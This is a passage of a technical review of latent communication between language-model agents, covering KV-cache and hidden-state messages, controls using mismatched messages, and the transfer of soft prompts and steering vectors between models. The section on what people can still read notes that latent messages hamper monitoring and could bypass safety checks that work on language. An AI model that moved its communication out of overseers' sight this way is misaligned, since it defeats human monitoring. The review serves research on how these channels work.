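The rotation comes from a standard matrix formula, so it needs no gradient descent. The 64 resulting vectors go in front of the receiver's prompt, like a soft prompt.

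Peng and colleagues tested chains of four agents, all copies of the same model, that acted as planner, critic, refiner and judge. The tasks covered mathematics, medicine, science and programming. The table shows average scores in percent, over five tasks for the first two rows and eight for the others.

| Model | Single model | Text messages | StateBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.6 | 78.9 | 82.4 |
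| OLMo3-7B-Think | 71.8 | 73.9 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 70.2 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.9 | 78.1 | 81.0 |

Replacing the 64 vectors with random noise cut the Qwen3-4B average to 48.8%, far below what a single model achieves, so extra vectors alone don't explain the gain.

If the formulas are taken literally, however, the vectors may carry nothing more than the last 64 tokens of the text. Whitening turns almost any 64 points in a space of 2,560 dimensions into the same regular figure, just as it turns any triangle into an equilateral one. A rotation can then put the sender's points exactly on those of the tokens, and restoring the scale and average gives back the tokens' ordinary embeddings. The receiver would get these embeddings with only small differences, due to repeated tokens and a constant used in whitening.

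The calculation does not apply if the software fits one rotation to more than about 40 messages together, and Peng and colleagues say that it computes the alignment once per batch. The calculation also fits poorly with their finding that replacing the rotation with an ordinary linear fit lowered the average from 82.4% to 74.9%, because a linear fit should also reproduce the embeddings of so few tokens.

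Peng and colleagues offer an example of vectors carrying information beyond the tokens they came from. A receiver got vectors from the last 16 tokens of a medical plan, which named Plummer-Vinson syndrome as the best match. The receiver's summary of the plan mentioned koilonychia, a nail deformity that does not appear in those tokens. But koilonychia is a textbook sign of the syndrome, so the receiver could have supplied it from its own knowledge.

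### Passing on the KV cache

Hidden states passed as input must go through all of the receiver's layers. Passing the sender's KV cache instead avoids this computation, because the cache already holds keys and values for every layer.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, which links copies of one model without any training. Only the last agent writes text. The first agent reads the question and its role. Instead of choosing a token, the software then feeds the last layer's activation back in as the next input, up to 80 times. Before each step, it multiplies the activation by a matrix, calculated once from the weights, that maps each token's output vector as close as possible to that token's input embedding. The software then places the agent's whole cache in front of the next agent's cache, layer by layer.

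According to a theorem in the paper, this transfer is lossless, meaning that the receiver behaves as if it had processed the sender's inputs and latent steps itself. For copies of one model, passing on the cache therefore saves computation but conveys nothing that the same vectors would not convey as input. Any information beyond text must come from the latent steps, which never become tokens.

Zou and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. They report up to 14.6% higher accuracy than single models and text-based systems, 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens, and answers at least four times as fast.

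How many tokens LatentMAS saves depends on what it is compared with. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, LatentMAS with Qwen3-8B used 490 output tokens. That is 76.5% fewer than the 2,085 used by the text-based system, but only 25% fewer than the 656 used by a single model. These counts exclude the latent steps, each of which also requires a pass through the model. Accuracy was 98.8% for LatentMAS, 99.1% for the text-based system and 95.6% for the single model.

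Peng and colleagues tested LatentMAS themselves. It scored one to two points higher than text with the two smaller Qwen models and about as much lower with the largest. With OLMo3-7B-Think, it averaged 55.1%, compared with 73.9% for text. Peng and colleagues suggest that caches become incompatible when models have different layer structures, but all the agents in this test were copies of OLMo, so their layers matched. Perhaps OLMo performs poorly when given its own last-layer activations as inputs.

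Different models need a translator. In Cache-to-Cache, Fu and colleagues have both models read the same question. A trained network, the fuser, then takes the receiver's cache $C_n$ at layer $n$ and the sender's cache $C^{S}$ at a corresponding layer $g(n)$, and adds a correction to the receiver's:

$$C_n' = C_n + F_n\big(C_n,\, C^{S}_{g(n)}\big).$$

The software pairs the last layers of the two models, then the second-to-last, and so on. If the tokenizers split the question differently, it matches each of the receiver's tokens to the sender's token that covers most of it. A trained switch at each layer controls whether the fuser adds its correction. The weights of both models stay fixed, and the fuser is trained on 500,000 general examples. The fuser changes existing entries in the receiver's cache, so the cache doesn't get longer.

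Fu and colleagues first checked whether cache entries can hold such extra information. A model that saw a few worked examples before a question scored 63.4%, against 58.4% without them. When the researchers deleted the examples' cache entries before the model answered, it still scored 62.3%. The entries for the question itself had therefore retained most of the benefit.

Cache-to-Cache tested its method on four multiple-choice benchmarks, with pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Average accuracy was 6.4% to 14.2% higher than that of individual models and about 3.1% to 5.4% higher than with text messages, and answers came 2.5 times as fast as with text on average. With the two small Qwen models, an exchange took 445 milliseconds, about a quarter of the time for text but still longer than the receiver needed alone. Part of the gain may come from the fuser's training instead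 of the sender's message, since the models that exchanged text had no comparable training. Independent tests with mismatched messages better show how much the message contributes.

### How much of a message is necessary

Caches are much larger messages than text. The cache of Llama 3 8B takes up about a million bits per token, or some 130 megabytes for 1,000 tokens, while the text itself fits into a few kilobytes. The message also grows along a chain of agents, because each agent passes on the cache it received together with the entries for its own prompt and latent steps (*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, 2026). *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) proposes compressing the cache between agents to reduce this volume.

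A model can also send only some layers of its cache. *KVComm* (2025) selects layers using both the attention they attract and a bell-shaped weighting across layers, and needs only one sample to do this. It reports reducing communication by up to a factor of three, with results that match or exceed a setup intended as an upper limit. Selecting layers does not convert the entries from one model's format to another's, so a receiver can use them directly only if its cache has the same layout.

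Du and colleagues shortened Interlat's messages by training a sender to produce only a few vectors. Producing 8 vectors took less than 0.4 seconds, compared with 9.19 seconds for a full message. Performance was competitive, as they describe it, only on tasks seen in training, where the receiver succeeded 66.4% of the time with 8 vectors, 70.5% with a full message and 62.1% with no message. On unseen tasks, it succeeded 60.5% of the time with 8 vectors and 62.9% with 128, compared with 62.1% with no message.

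*LatCom* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compresses the messages of several senders together. Three agents, for mathematics, science and programming, each take 40 latent steps. A trained compressor reduces the resulting 120 vectors to 64, which go before the receiver's prompt. Training changes only the compressor's weights, and all the models come from one family. With Qwen3-4B, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 76.3%, compared with 75.9% for LatentMAS and 75.6% for text. LatCom ran 2.46 times as fast as LatentMAS and used 70.3% fewer output tokens.

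The researchers also varied the number of vectors that the receiver gets. Accuracy in percent was as follows.

| Vectors | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.2 | 88.5 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 88.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 81.5 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 92.8 | 90.9 |

Sixteen vectors worked nearly as well as 64, which is plausible because the senders' vectors resemble one another. Zhang and colleagues calculated the vectors' effective rank, an estimate of how many directions they vary along. On GSM8K, the effective rank of all 120 vectors together was only about 16, so by this measure latent messages use a tiny part of the space available to them.

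LatCom's baselines do not include a model working alone, so the scores show that a short message can replace a long one, but not how much of the accuracy depends on receiving a message at all.

### What people can still read

When models exchange text, people can read what passed between them. With CIPHER, software can produce a partial record by replacing each average with the nearest token. In the example above, $(0.6, 0.4)$ would become "nine", so the record would leave out the 40% chance of "six", which is the information that CIPHER adds to text.

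In StateBridge and the full-length version of Interlat, the sender writes its message as text before the software extracts the hidden states. An operator could store this text, though the hidden states may also reflect things the text does not mention. In the other systems, the sender writes no text, so a chain of four agents in LatentMAS leaves only the last agent's answer as text.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that latent messages make debugging and monitoring harder, and could in theory get around safety mechanisms that check language. Ramesh and Li suggest translating an activation by the beliefs it produces in the receiving model. Their game does this on a small scale, because asking the receiver which country Alice is in reveals part of what the vector contained, though the method would miss anything nobody thinks to ask about.

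## Do the receiving models use what a latent message contains?

Systems that pass latent messages often score higher than a single model, but a higher score alone does not show that the receiving model uses the message's specific content, as the third working test for a control language requires. An inserted KV cache might also raise the score by changing how long the receiver reasons or how it words its answer.

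Inserting a message can also lower accuracy, whatever the message contains. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, had one Qwen model draft answers to 200 questions and another, the critic, decide whether to keep or replace them. Without a message, the critic corrected one more answer than it spoiled. When the researchers put 16 vectors encoding the first model's decision before the critic's prompt, the critic spoiled 36 more answers than it corrected. With either shuffled vectors or random token embeddings, it spoiled 46 more than it corrected. Much of the damage arose because the critic often failed to state its decision in the required form, which counted as a wrong answer.

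### The mismatched-message control

Researchers can test whether the receiver uses a message's content by replacing the message with one the same sender made from a different question. This mismatched message should bring whatever benefit or harm comes with any well-formed message, so it separates those effects from communication. Random numbers are a poorer control because they look unlike anything the sender would produce.

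Let $U$ be the receiver's average accuracy with the right message, a mismatched one or none. Then

$$U_{\mathrm{right}} - U_{\mathrm{none}} = (U_{\mathrm{mismatched}} - U_{\mathrm{none}}) + (U_{\mathrm{right}} - U_{\mathrm{mismatched}}).$$

The total effect of the message is the effect of a mismatched message plus the effect of the right content. This always holds, because $U_{\mathrm{mismatched}}$ cancels out when the two are added. Gazzaev and colleagues call the total the presence effect and the second term the content effect.

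In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) applied this to LatentMAS, which passes KV caches between copies of one model. For each question, they ran the receiver with no message, with the right message, and with each of four mismatched messages of similar length from the same benchmark. They averaged the results of the four mismatched runs. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

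| Model and benchmark | Questions | Total effect | Mismatched message | Right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

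On GSM8K, a mismatched message lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about six points, and the right content made up for most of that loss, so messages made almost no difference in total. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the same model gained 15 points with messages, but more than half of this gain remained when the message came from a different problem.

The samples are small. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the 95% confidence intervals of both parts exclude zero. The content effect of 6.67 points on MATH-500 amounts to four questions, with an interval from 0.42 to 12.50. Both parts change sign on GSM8K in the 8-billion-parameter model, but 2.29 points is fewer than three of the 120 answers, so this is weak evidence that the larger model uses messages differently. On ARC-Challenge, the intervals include zero.

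Zhang and Emu also measured how much a message changed the probabilities of the receiver's first token. In Qwen3-8B, whether there was a message affected these probabilities far more than which question the message came from. The size of the change predicted accuracy poorly. Some runs on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge showed large changes without any overall gain in accuracy, while accuracy on MATH-500 rose even in runs with small changes.

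### A message the receiver makes for itself

A message with the right content might help only because it adds computation on the same question, which the receiver could do without a sender. Zhang and Emu tested this by having the receiver produce a message for itself through the same interface, with the same amount of computation.

For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the receiver scored 5.17 points higher with the sender's message than with a mismatched one, but 2.00 points lower than with its own message. The interval for the second difference includes zero, so there is no sign that the receiver benefited from a separate sender.

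The result for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 is harder to explain. Accuracy with the sender's message was 10.00 points higher than with the receiver's own message (interval 2.50 to 20.00), but only 1.88 points higher than with a mismatched message. Zhang and Emu conclude that a separate agent can add value even when the content specific to the question adds little. But accuracy with the sender's message was also 10.00 points higher than with no message, so the receiver's own message about the right problem did not help, while the sender's messages about other problems raised accuracy by about eight points. Since all agents in LatentMAS are copies of one model, the sender is unlikely to be better at mathematics. Its advantage may come from its role instructions, which are also stored in its cache. With 40 questions and one run each, chance could also explain much of the advantage.

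### Facts that only the sender has

When a mismatched message works as well as the right one, either the channel failed to carry the content or the receiver did not need it. Cheng and colleagues distinguished these explanations by testing LatentMAS on questions the receiver could not answer alone. The sender read four lines such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The names and signal words were random letters, so no model could know them from training. The receiver saw only a question that named one signal word and asked which of four names, labeled A to D, kept it.

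The researchers took mismatched caches from other questions in the same batch of 20, so the matched and mismatched conditions used the same caches and differed only in which question each cache was paired with. They also made irrelevant caches by having the sender read a list in the same format that lacked the information needed to answer the question.

In three runs of 500 questions, Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly with the right cache. With irrelevant caches, it scored 23% to 25%, about chance for four options. With mismatched caches, taken from other questions, it scored about 11%, because in about 64% of cases it gave the letter that would have been correct for the question the cache came from. With irrelevant caches, that rate was 21% to 23%. This is stronger evidence that the receiver uses the cache than a high score would be, because even misleading content changed the answers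 in a predictable direction.

It also means that a mismatched message is not always a neutral baseline. Caches with the right content scored about 89 points higher than mismatched caches, but some of that gap comes from the harm done by wrong facts. They scored 76 points higher than irrelevant caches.

The right content had a similarly large effect in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's phi-4. Mistral-Nemo-12B answered 84% to 86% of questions correctly with the right cache, and almost 100% with the same facts in the prompt. Qwen3-8B also answered every question correctly when the facts were in short prose paragraphs instead of a list. LatentMAS did not work in Llama-3.2-3B. The software rescales activations before feeding them back in as inputs. In this model, the rescaling shrank them by a factor of about 83, and even one latent step per agent made the text incoherent.

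A perfect score still does not show that the models exchanged unverbalized thoughts. LatentMAS passes on the whole cache, including the entries for the sender's prompt, so the receiver could have found the facts in the entries for the list, much as if the list had been in its own prompt. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the entries from the latest latent steps, accuracy fell to about 3.5% with both correct and mismatched caches. But only about 19% of the outputs contained an answer that the software could read, so the test does not settle whether latent steps can carry facts.

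### Questions the receiver can answer alone

Cheng and colleagues then swapped caches on standard benchmarks, where sender and receiver see the same question. They used 500 questions from each benchmark and ran each condition five times. MedQA consists of questions from medical licensing exams. The table shows accuracy in percent for the cases where they also tested the receiver without a cache.

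| Model and benchmark | No cache | Mismatched cache | Right cache | Effect of the right content (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 92.4 | 89.2 | 90.8 | +1.52 (1.08 to 1.96) |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 95.6 | 88.1 | 88.3 | +0.20 (−1.19 to 1.59) |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 0.00 (−0.98 to 0.98) |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.6 | 97.0 | 96.6 | −0.36 (−1.08 to 0.36) |
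| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 64.2 | 74.8 | 75.2 | +0.40 (−1.34 to 2.14) |

Correct and mismatched caches gave almost the same accuracy, even where having a cache made a large difference. On MedQA, the correct cache raised accuracy by 11.0 points and a mismatched one raised it by 10.6. On ARC-Challenge, any cache lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by more than seven points.

Better formatting alone could account for the whole gain on MedQA. Without a cache, the receiver gave 554 answers out of 2,500 that the scoring software could not read, compared with 34 when it had the right cache. By these figures, about 82% of the readable answers were correct without a cache and 76% with it. This doesn't show that the cache made the model worse at medicine, because the unreadable answers may have come from harder questions.

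Cheng and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K agree in direction with those of Zhang and Emu. In both audits, the correct message slightly lowered accuracy, and a mismatched message lowered it more. The difference between the two messages was about 1.5 points in Cheng and colleagues' audit, which used a much larger sample, and 5 points in Zhang and Emu's.

The caches did affect the receivers' answers, because random numbers with the same average and spread as a real cache reduced accuracy to below 2% on nearly every run. Another test reused the made-up facts but also included them in the receiver's prompt. Qwen3-8B then answered every question correctly, whether the cache was right, irrelevant or mismatched. The cache that had added 76 points earlier therefore added nothing once the receiver had the facts as text, but the score was already 100%, so the test could not have shown an improvement.

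### What the equivalence test can exclude

An ordinary significance test cannot show that the right content has no benefit. A nonsignificant result may mean that there is no difference, or that the sample is too small to detect one. An equivalence test instead starts from the assumption that the effect is large and checks whether the data rule this out.

Let $\tau$ be the true effect of the right content, and let $\delta$ be the smallest effect that would count as important. The test tries to reject two hypotheses:

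$$\tau \le -\delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tau \ge \delta.$$

If the test rejects both hypotheses, we can conclude that $\tau$ lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, with the usual 5% risk of error. In practice, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between those limits. Cheng and colleagues set $\delta$ at 2.8 points before they saw any results, because Zou and colleagues had reported that this form of LatentMAS gained an average of 2.8% over the text-based system.

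All seven combinations of a Qwen3 model and a benchmark passed, including two with Qwen3-14B. Mistral-Nemo did not pass on either of its two benchmarks. Its intervals lay within the limits, but the results missed the stricter threshold that corrects for the higher chance of a false pass when running two tests. The right content gave Mistral-Nemo no detectable advantage, but the test did not establish an upper limit on any advantage.

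A result can pass the test even if the right content has a small effect. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the right content added a statistically detectable 1.5 points. None of the seven results would have passed with a limit of half a point, and only two with a limit of one point. An effect this small matters because the gains that Zou and colleagues reported for the same models and benchmarks were also small, from −1.6 to +2.3 points. The right content could account for the entire reported gain of 0.3 points on MedQA. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the interval for the content's effect excludes the reported gain of 1.5 points.

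The intervals also cover only the randomness in how the receiver writes its answers, because every run used the same questions and the same assignment of mismatched caches. Resampling the questions as well widened the intervals, but they remained within 2.8 points for the Qwen models. The models may also have memorized some of the GSM8K questions, which came from the dataset's training set. On 500 questions from the official test set, the effect in Qwen3-8B was still close to zero, at −0.64 points.

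The test cannot rule out larger effects on harder tasks. Qwen models solve about 90% or more of the questions in GSM8K and ARC-Challenge without help, so the sender has little to add. Cheng and colleagues did not test MATH-500, where Zhang and Emu estimated that the right content adds 6.67 points for Qwen3-4B. Caches may also carry general hints that help with any problem of the same type. A mismatched cache from the same benchmark would carry these hints too, so their benefit is included in the control's measure of the effect of having any message.

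### The same test on two other channels

Cheng and colleagues also used the made-up facts to test KVComm, which sends only selected layers of the cache, and Cache-to-Cache, which uses a trained network to merge one model's cache into another's. Qwen3-8B was the receiver in all three systems and answered almost every question correctly when given the facts as text. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs of 500 questions.

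| System | Right cache | Mismatched cache | Irrelevant cache | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100.0 | 11.1 | 24.3 | 1.8 |
| KVComm | 31.6 | 22.6 | 23.8 | 24.3 |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23.0 | 22.7 | 21.3 | 6.0 |

KVComm transferred part of the content. The right cache beat every control in every run by about 6 to 11 points, roughly a tenth of the effect in LatentMAS. The software sent the cache from 11 of the model's 36 layers and chose those layers using questions of the same kind as those in the test, which should have favored the method.

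With Cache-to-Cache, Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the facts. The difference between right and mismatched caches was +2.0, +0.6 and −1.8 points in the three runs. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy to 6%, so the network's output did affect the receiver. On its own, that comparison would have suggested that the channel carried useful content. The result was similar when the facts were written in prose, so the unusual list format is less likely to have been the problem.

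The gains Fu and colleagues reported for Cache-to-Cache could still be real. They designed the system for two models that read the same question, so it may never have learned to pass on facts that only one of them has seen. The audit also covered only one released network, which connects Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B, while most of the published results involve a much smaller receiver.

### A chess engine as the sender

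The made-up facts test whether a message gets through, but they are easier to put into words than a chess engine's assessment of a position. In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the sender is the engine Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that evaluates positions without using language.

When the language model queries the engine about a position, the software records 1,024 numbers from the engine's second-to-last layer. A small network turns these numbers into 32 vectors, called latent tokens, that go into the language model's input. The researchers first trained only this network, so that the frozen language model could name the engine's preferred move from the latent tokens. They then trained the network and the language model together by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, without changing the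 engine.

For comparison, a second version of the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had the same training but received the engine's output as text. This text listed the top moves with evaluations, the chances of a win, draw or loss, and the likely continuations. One task was to predict the move that a human player of a given rating had made, which is often not the best move. The model that received only latent tokens matched 52.7% of human moves, and the one that received only text matched 45.0%. Providing both raised the score only slightly, to 53.3%.

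The gap was widest when the models had to predict how interesting users of the chess site Lichess had found a puzzle. Their predictions correlated with users' votes at 0.52 with latent tokens and 0.08 with text. Harini S I and colleagues attribute this to features of the engine's state that its standard text output leaves out, such as how it spreads its preferences over all the legal moves. In Go, the latent version matched 48% to 50% of human moves, depending on the players' rank, and the text version matched 36% to 39%.

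Latent tokens might help merely by giving the model 32 extra tokens to compute with. To test this, the researchers retrained the full system, which gets both text and latent tokens, with some of the 32 latent tokens replaced by tokens from other positions. This kept the number of tokens the same and made only part of their content wrong. The table shows the percentage of human moves matched, the correlations for puzzle interest and difficulty, and a judge model's rating of game commentary on a scale from 0 to 1.

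| What the model gets from the engine | Human moves | Interest | Difficulty | Commentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and latent tokens | 53 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| The same, with 4 tokens swapped | 52 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| The same, with 8 tokens swapped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Text only | 45 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Performance fell as more tokens came from the wrong board position, so the extra tokens alone do not explain the advantage. But the researchers never swapped more than a quarter of the tokens, and they did so during training, so the test measures how well a model can learn from partly wrong messages. A closer equivalent to the mismatched-message control would give the trained model all 32 tokens from another board position. Another control also suggests that extra tokens are not enough. When the 32 vectors came from a network that encodes the board but does not play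 chess, the model matched only 39% of human moves, and the correlation for interest was 0.08.

This result is better evidence than either audit of LatentMAS that latent messages can carry content that is hard to put into words. The receiver cannot recompute the engine's state, and the text version had the same training and access to the same engine. In the LatentMAS audits, the sender was a copy of the receiver, and its cache came largely from text that the receiver could have read itself.

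The paper still compares the latent message with only one kind of text report, which had about 150 tokens per call to the engine. A longer report could have listed the probability of every legal move. It is also unclear what the latent tokens supply, because a small network trained to predict interest directly from the engine's activations failed, with a correlation of −0.07. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. One table gives the full system's score on games unlike those in its training data as 49%, and another gives it as 57%.

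The researchers also asked 12 experienced players to read the systems' commentary on 15 positions and estimate who was winning. On the five most complex positions, their estimates correlated with an engine's evaluation at 0.69 when they read the latent version's commentary and 0.28 when they read the text version's. Five positions is a very small sample, but if the difference is real, the language model put into words something useful that the engine's standard text output did not convey. That would mean a model that has learned to read latent tokens can express at least some of their content in ordinary language.

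## Does a control signal made for one model work in another?

Different models can use the same text because each model converts it into its own vectors, but a soft prompt or steering vector skips this conversion. Its values are specific to one model's coordinates, and another model can have different coordinates even if it behaves the same way.

### One model in two sets of coordinates

Suppose an engineer picks any invertible matrix $M$ and rewrites a model's weights so that each activation $h$ at some layer becomes $Mh$. The engineer also multiplies the weights applied to this layer's activations by $M^{-1}$. The later layers then compute with $M^{-1}Mh = h$, as before, so the model gives the same output for every input, but every activation at that layer has new coordinates.

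A 90-degree rotation, which turns $(x,y)$ into $(-y,x)$, illustrates the effect on a steering vector. Suppose an activation is $(2,1)$, the steering vector is $(2,0)$, and the next layer uses only the first coordinate. Without steering, that coordinate is 2. Adding the steering vector changes the activation to $(4,1)$, so the layer uses 4 instead.

In the rotated model, the activation is $(-1,2)$. The next layer has to undo the rotation, so it reads the second coordinate, which is again 2. Adding the rotated steering vector, $(0,2)$, gives $(-1,4)$, and the layer reads 4, as in the original model. But adding the original vector, $(2,0)$, gives $(1,2)$, so the layer still reads 2 and the vector has no effect.

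After a 180-degree rotation, the original vector would have the opposite effect. The activation becomes $(-2,-1)$, and the next layer reads the first coordinate with its sign reversed. Adding the vector $(2,0)$ gives $(0,-1)$, which lowers the reading from 2 to 0.

For any steering vector that works in one model, there is another model with identical behavior in which the same vector has no effect or the opposite effect. The same is true of soft prompts, because an engineer can rotate the embedding table and everything after it without changing the model's behavior.

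In a real transformer, every layer adds to the same residual stream, so the engineer would have to rotate the whole stream. Normalization also restricts $M$. Murphy and Brostow prove that one common kind permits only rotations and reflections, combined with uniform scaling. If $M$ stretched some directions more than others, no fixed matrix in the next layer could undo the effect. But rotations are enough for the argument, and there are infinitely many of them.

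Separately trained models start from different random weights, so we should not expect their coordinates to match. Models fine-tuned from the same base are a likely exception, since fine-tuning starts from the base model's coordinates.

Rotating a model's vectors preserves their lengths and the angles between them. If the vectors for "dog" and "puppy" point in similar directions in one model, they also do in its rotated copy. Two models could therefore share an arrangement of directions without sharing any coordinates. Using that shared arrangement requires fitting an alignment map, usually from pairs of vectors that represent the same word or text in both models.

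### Moving a soft prompt

Soft prompts fail almost completely when moved to another model without mapping their vectors to that model. Wu, Wu and Mou (2023), in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, trained soft prompts of five vectors on BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models that fill in missing words. Each prompt was for one of 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. The base versions of both models have embeddings of 768 numbers, so each can take the other's vectors unchanged. Prompts moved this way scored about 0.1%, while prompts trained on the receiving model scored 46% in RoBERTa and 51% in BERT. Between the large versions, moved prompts scored 6.3% in one direction and 0.5% in the other.

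Su and colleagues (2022) proposed training a small network, a projector, to convert one model's soft prompts for use in another. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the projector needs either examples of the task or soft prompts trained on both models for the same tasks. It also works for only one pair of models.

Wu and colleagues use neither kind of data. They describe each vector by its position relative to 8,192 tokens that both models have in their vocabularies, called anchors. If the anchors have the embeddings $a_1,\dots,a_k$ in the source model, a soft-prompt vector $s$ has the relative coordinates

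$$r(s) = \big(\cos(s,a_1),\,\dots,\,\cos(s,a_k)\big).$$

Suppose a vector has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with "city", −0.1 with "seven", and so on for the other anchors. The method uses gradient descent to find a vector in the receiving model whose similarities to that model's own embeddings of the same anchors are as close as possible to these values. Because cosine similarity ignores length, the method then rescales the result to the usual length of the receiving model's embeddings.

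A rotation doesn't change the cosines, so the method would recover the right direction if two models differed only by a rotation. It also works between models of different widths. The table shows accuracy in percent for prompts trained on RoBERTa-base and moved to five other models, including two versions of ALBERT, a relative of BERT. The projector in this comparison learned only from the anchor words. The last two rows show prompts that did not come from another model.

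| Prompt | BERT base | BERT large | RoBERTa large | ALBERT base | ALBERT large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest words | 12.3 | 10.4 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Projector | 23.5 | 17.5 | 20.2 | 11.6 | 14.4 |
| Relative coordinates | 31.3 | 27.5 | 25.1 | 26.1 | 24.7 |
| Written by people | 30.6 | 32.2 | 23.6 | 18.6 | 24.4 |
| Trained on the receiving model | 50.6 | 52.0 | 41.1 | 43.0 | 43.8 |

The prompts transferred from RoBERTa base beat the human-written ones in four of the five other models, but they scored far below soft prompts trained on the receiving model. RoBERTa base was the best source. Prompts from BERT base beat the human-written ones in only one of the five other models, and prompts from RoBERTa large never scored above 12.5%.

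Converting prompts to relative coordinates loses little accuracy by itself. When Wu and colleagues converted RoBERTa large's prompts and then searched for matching vectors in the same model, accuracy was 40.9%, compared with 41.1% for the originals. They suggest that many different soft prompts perform a task equally well, especially in large models, and that the one training happens to find contains much that is specific to its model. This fits Khashabi and colleagues' finding that a good soft prompt can be found close to almost any text.

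If prompts are partly specific to the model they were trained on, combining prompts from two models should help by averaging some of that out. RoBERTa base scored 17.7% with prompts from BERT base, 7.6% with prompts from BERT large and 27.6% with vectors fitted to match both. But these are small, old models tested on filling in a single missing word, so the numbers may not apply to modern chat models.

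### Steering vectors within a model family

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) compares models that differ in size but share a tokenizer. It calculates the cosine similarities between the vectors for the same 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlates the results across models. In the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, tokens with similar vectors in one model tended to have similar vectors in the others, but agreement was low in Google's Gemma 2 family. The larger Llama 3 models use one set of vectors to represent input tokens and another to score possible next tokens, and only the scoring vectors agreed well.

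The researchers used this agreement to move steering vectors. From the scoring vectors $u_w$ of 100,000 tokens, they fitted the matrix $A$ that best carries the source model's vectors onto the target's:

$$A = \arg\min_{A} \sum_w \lVert A\,u_w^{\mathrm{source}} - u_w^{\mathrm{target}} \rVert^2.$$

They then added $\alpha A v$ to the target's activations, where $v$ is the source model's steering vector. The scoring vectors belong to the end of the model, but steering happens partway through, so the method can work only if each model keeps roughly the same coordinates from layer to layer. This is plausible because all of a model's layers add to one residual stream.

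Lee and colleagues report that vectors for seven behaviors, including flattery and refusal, could still steer a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters when transferred from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion. They tested only whether the vectors made one of two given answers more likely. They also assume that models in a family share much of their training data, so success within a family is weak evidence that a vector could move between unrelated models.

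### The best detector is not the best steering vector

Researchers use directions in activation space both to detect concepts and to steer models. A detector, or probe, scores how strongly a text shows a concept by taking the dot product $w \cdot h$ of a direction $w$ and an activation $h$. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested whether the same direction is best for both purposes and then moved both kinds of direction between models from different families.

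A good detector has to account for how much activations vary among texts of the same class. Suppose the mean activations for true and false statements differ by $(1,1)$, and the variance within each class is 9 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The first coordinate is much noisier, so a detector should rely mostly on the second. For steering, the mean-difference vector $(1,1)$ may still be better.

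To compare the directions between these two extremes, Sadeghi and Becker used the formula

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the mean-difference vector, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the classes, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the direction depend less on the noise. In the example, $\lambda = 0$ gives a direction proportional to $(0.11, 1)$ and $\lambda = 5$ gives one proportional to $(0.43, 1)$. A very large $\lambda$ gives almost exactly the mean-difference direction.

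The experiments used chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They tested two concepts, whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. The researchers measured detection by how often a random text with the concept scored higher than a random text without it, so 50% is chance. For steering, they compared directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on unrelated sentences by the same small amount, because a direction could otherwise appear more effective just by disturbing the model more.

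The best detectors were right 96% to 98% of the time, while the mean-difference vectors were right 60% to 89% of the time when used as detectors. In all six combinations of model and concept, steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the mean-difference vector's steering effect. Gemma's mean-difference vector for truthfulness was the least accurate detector, at 60%, but it still steered the model.

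The gap was smaller for sentiment, where the best detectors steered about as well as the mean-difference vectors. Some intermediate directions steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. This advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the researchers used the same texts for detection and steering. Even then, the best detectors and the best steering directions differed in all six combinations. In a test across ten depths, the pattern held in 59 of 60 cases.

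### Which of the two transfers better

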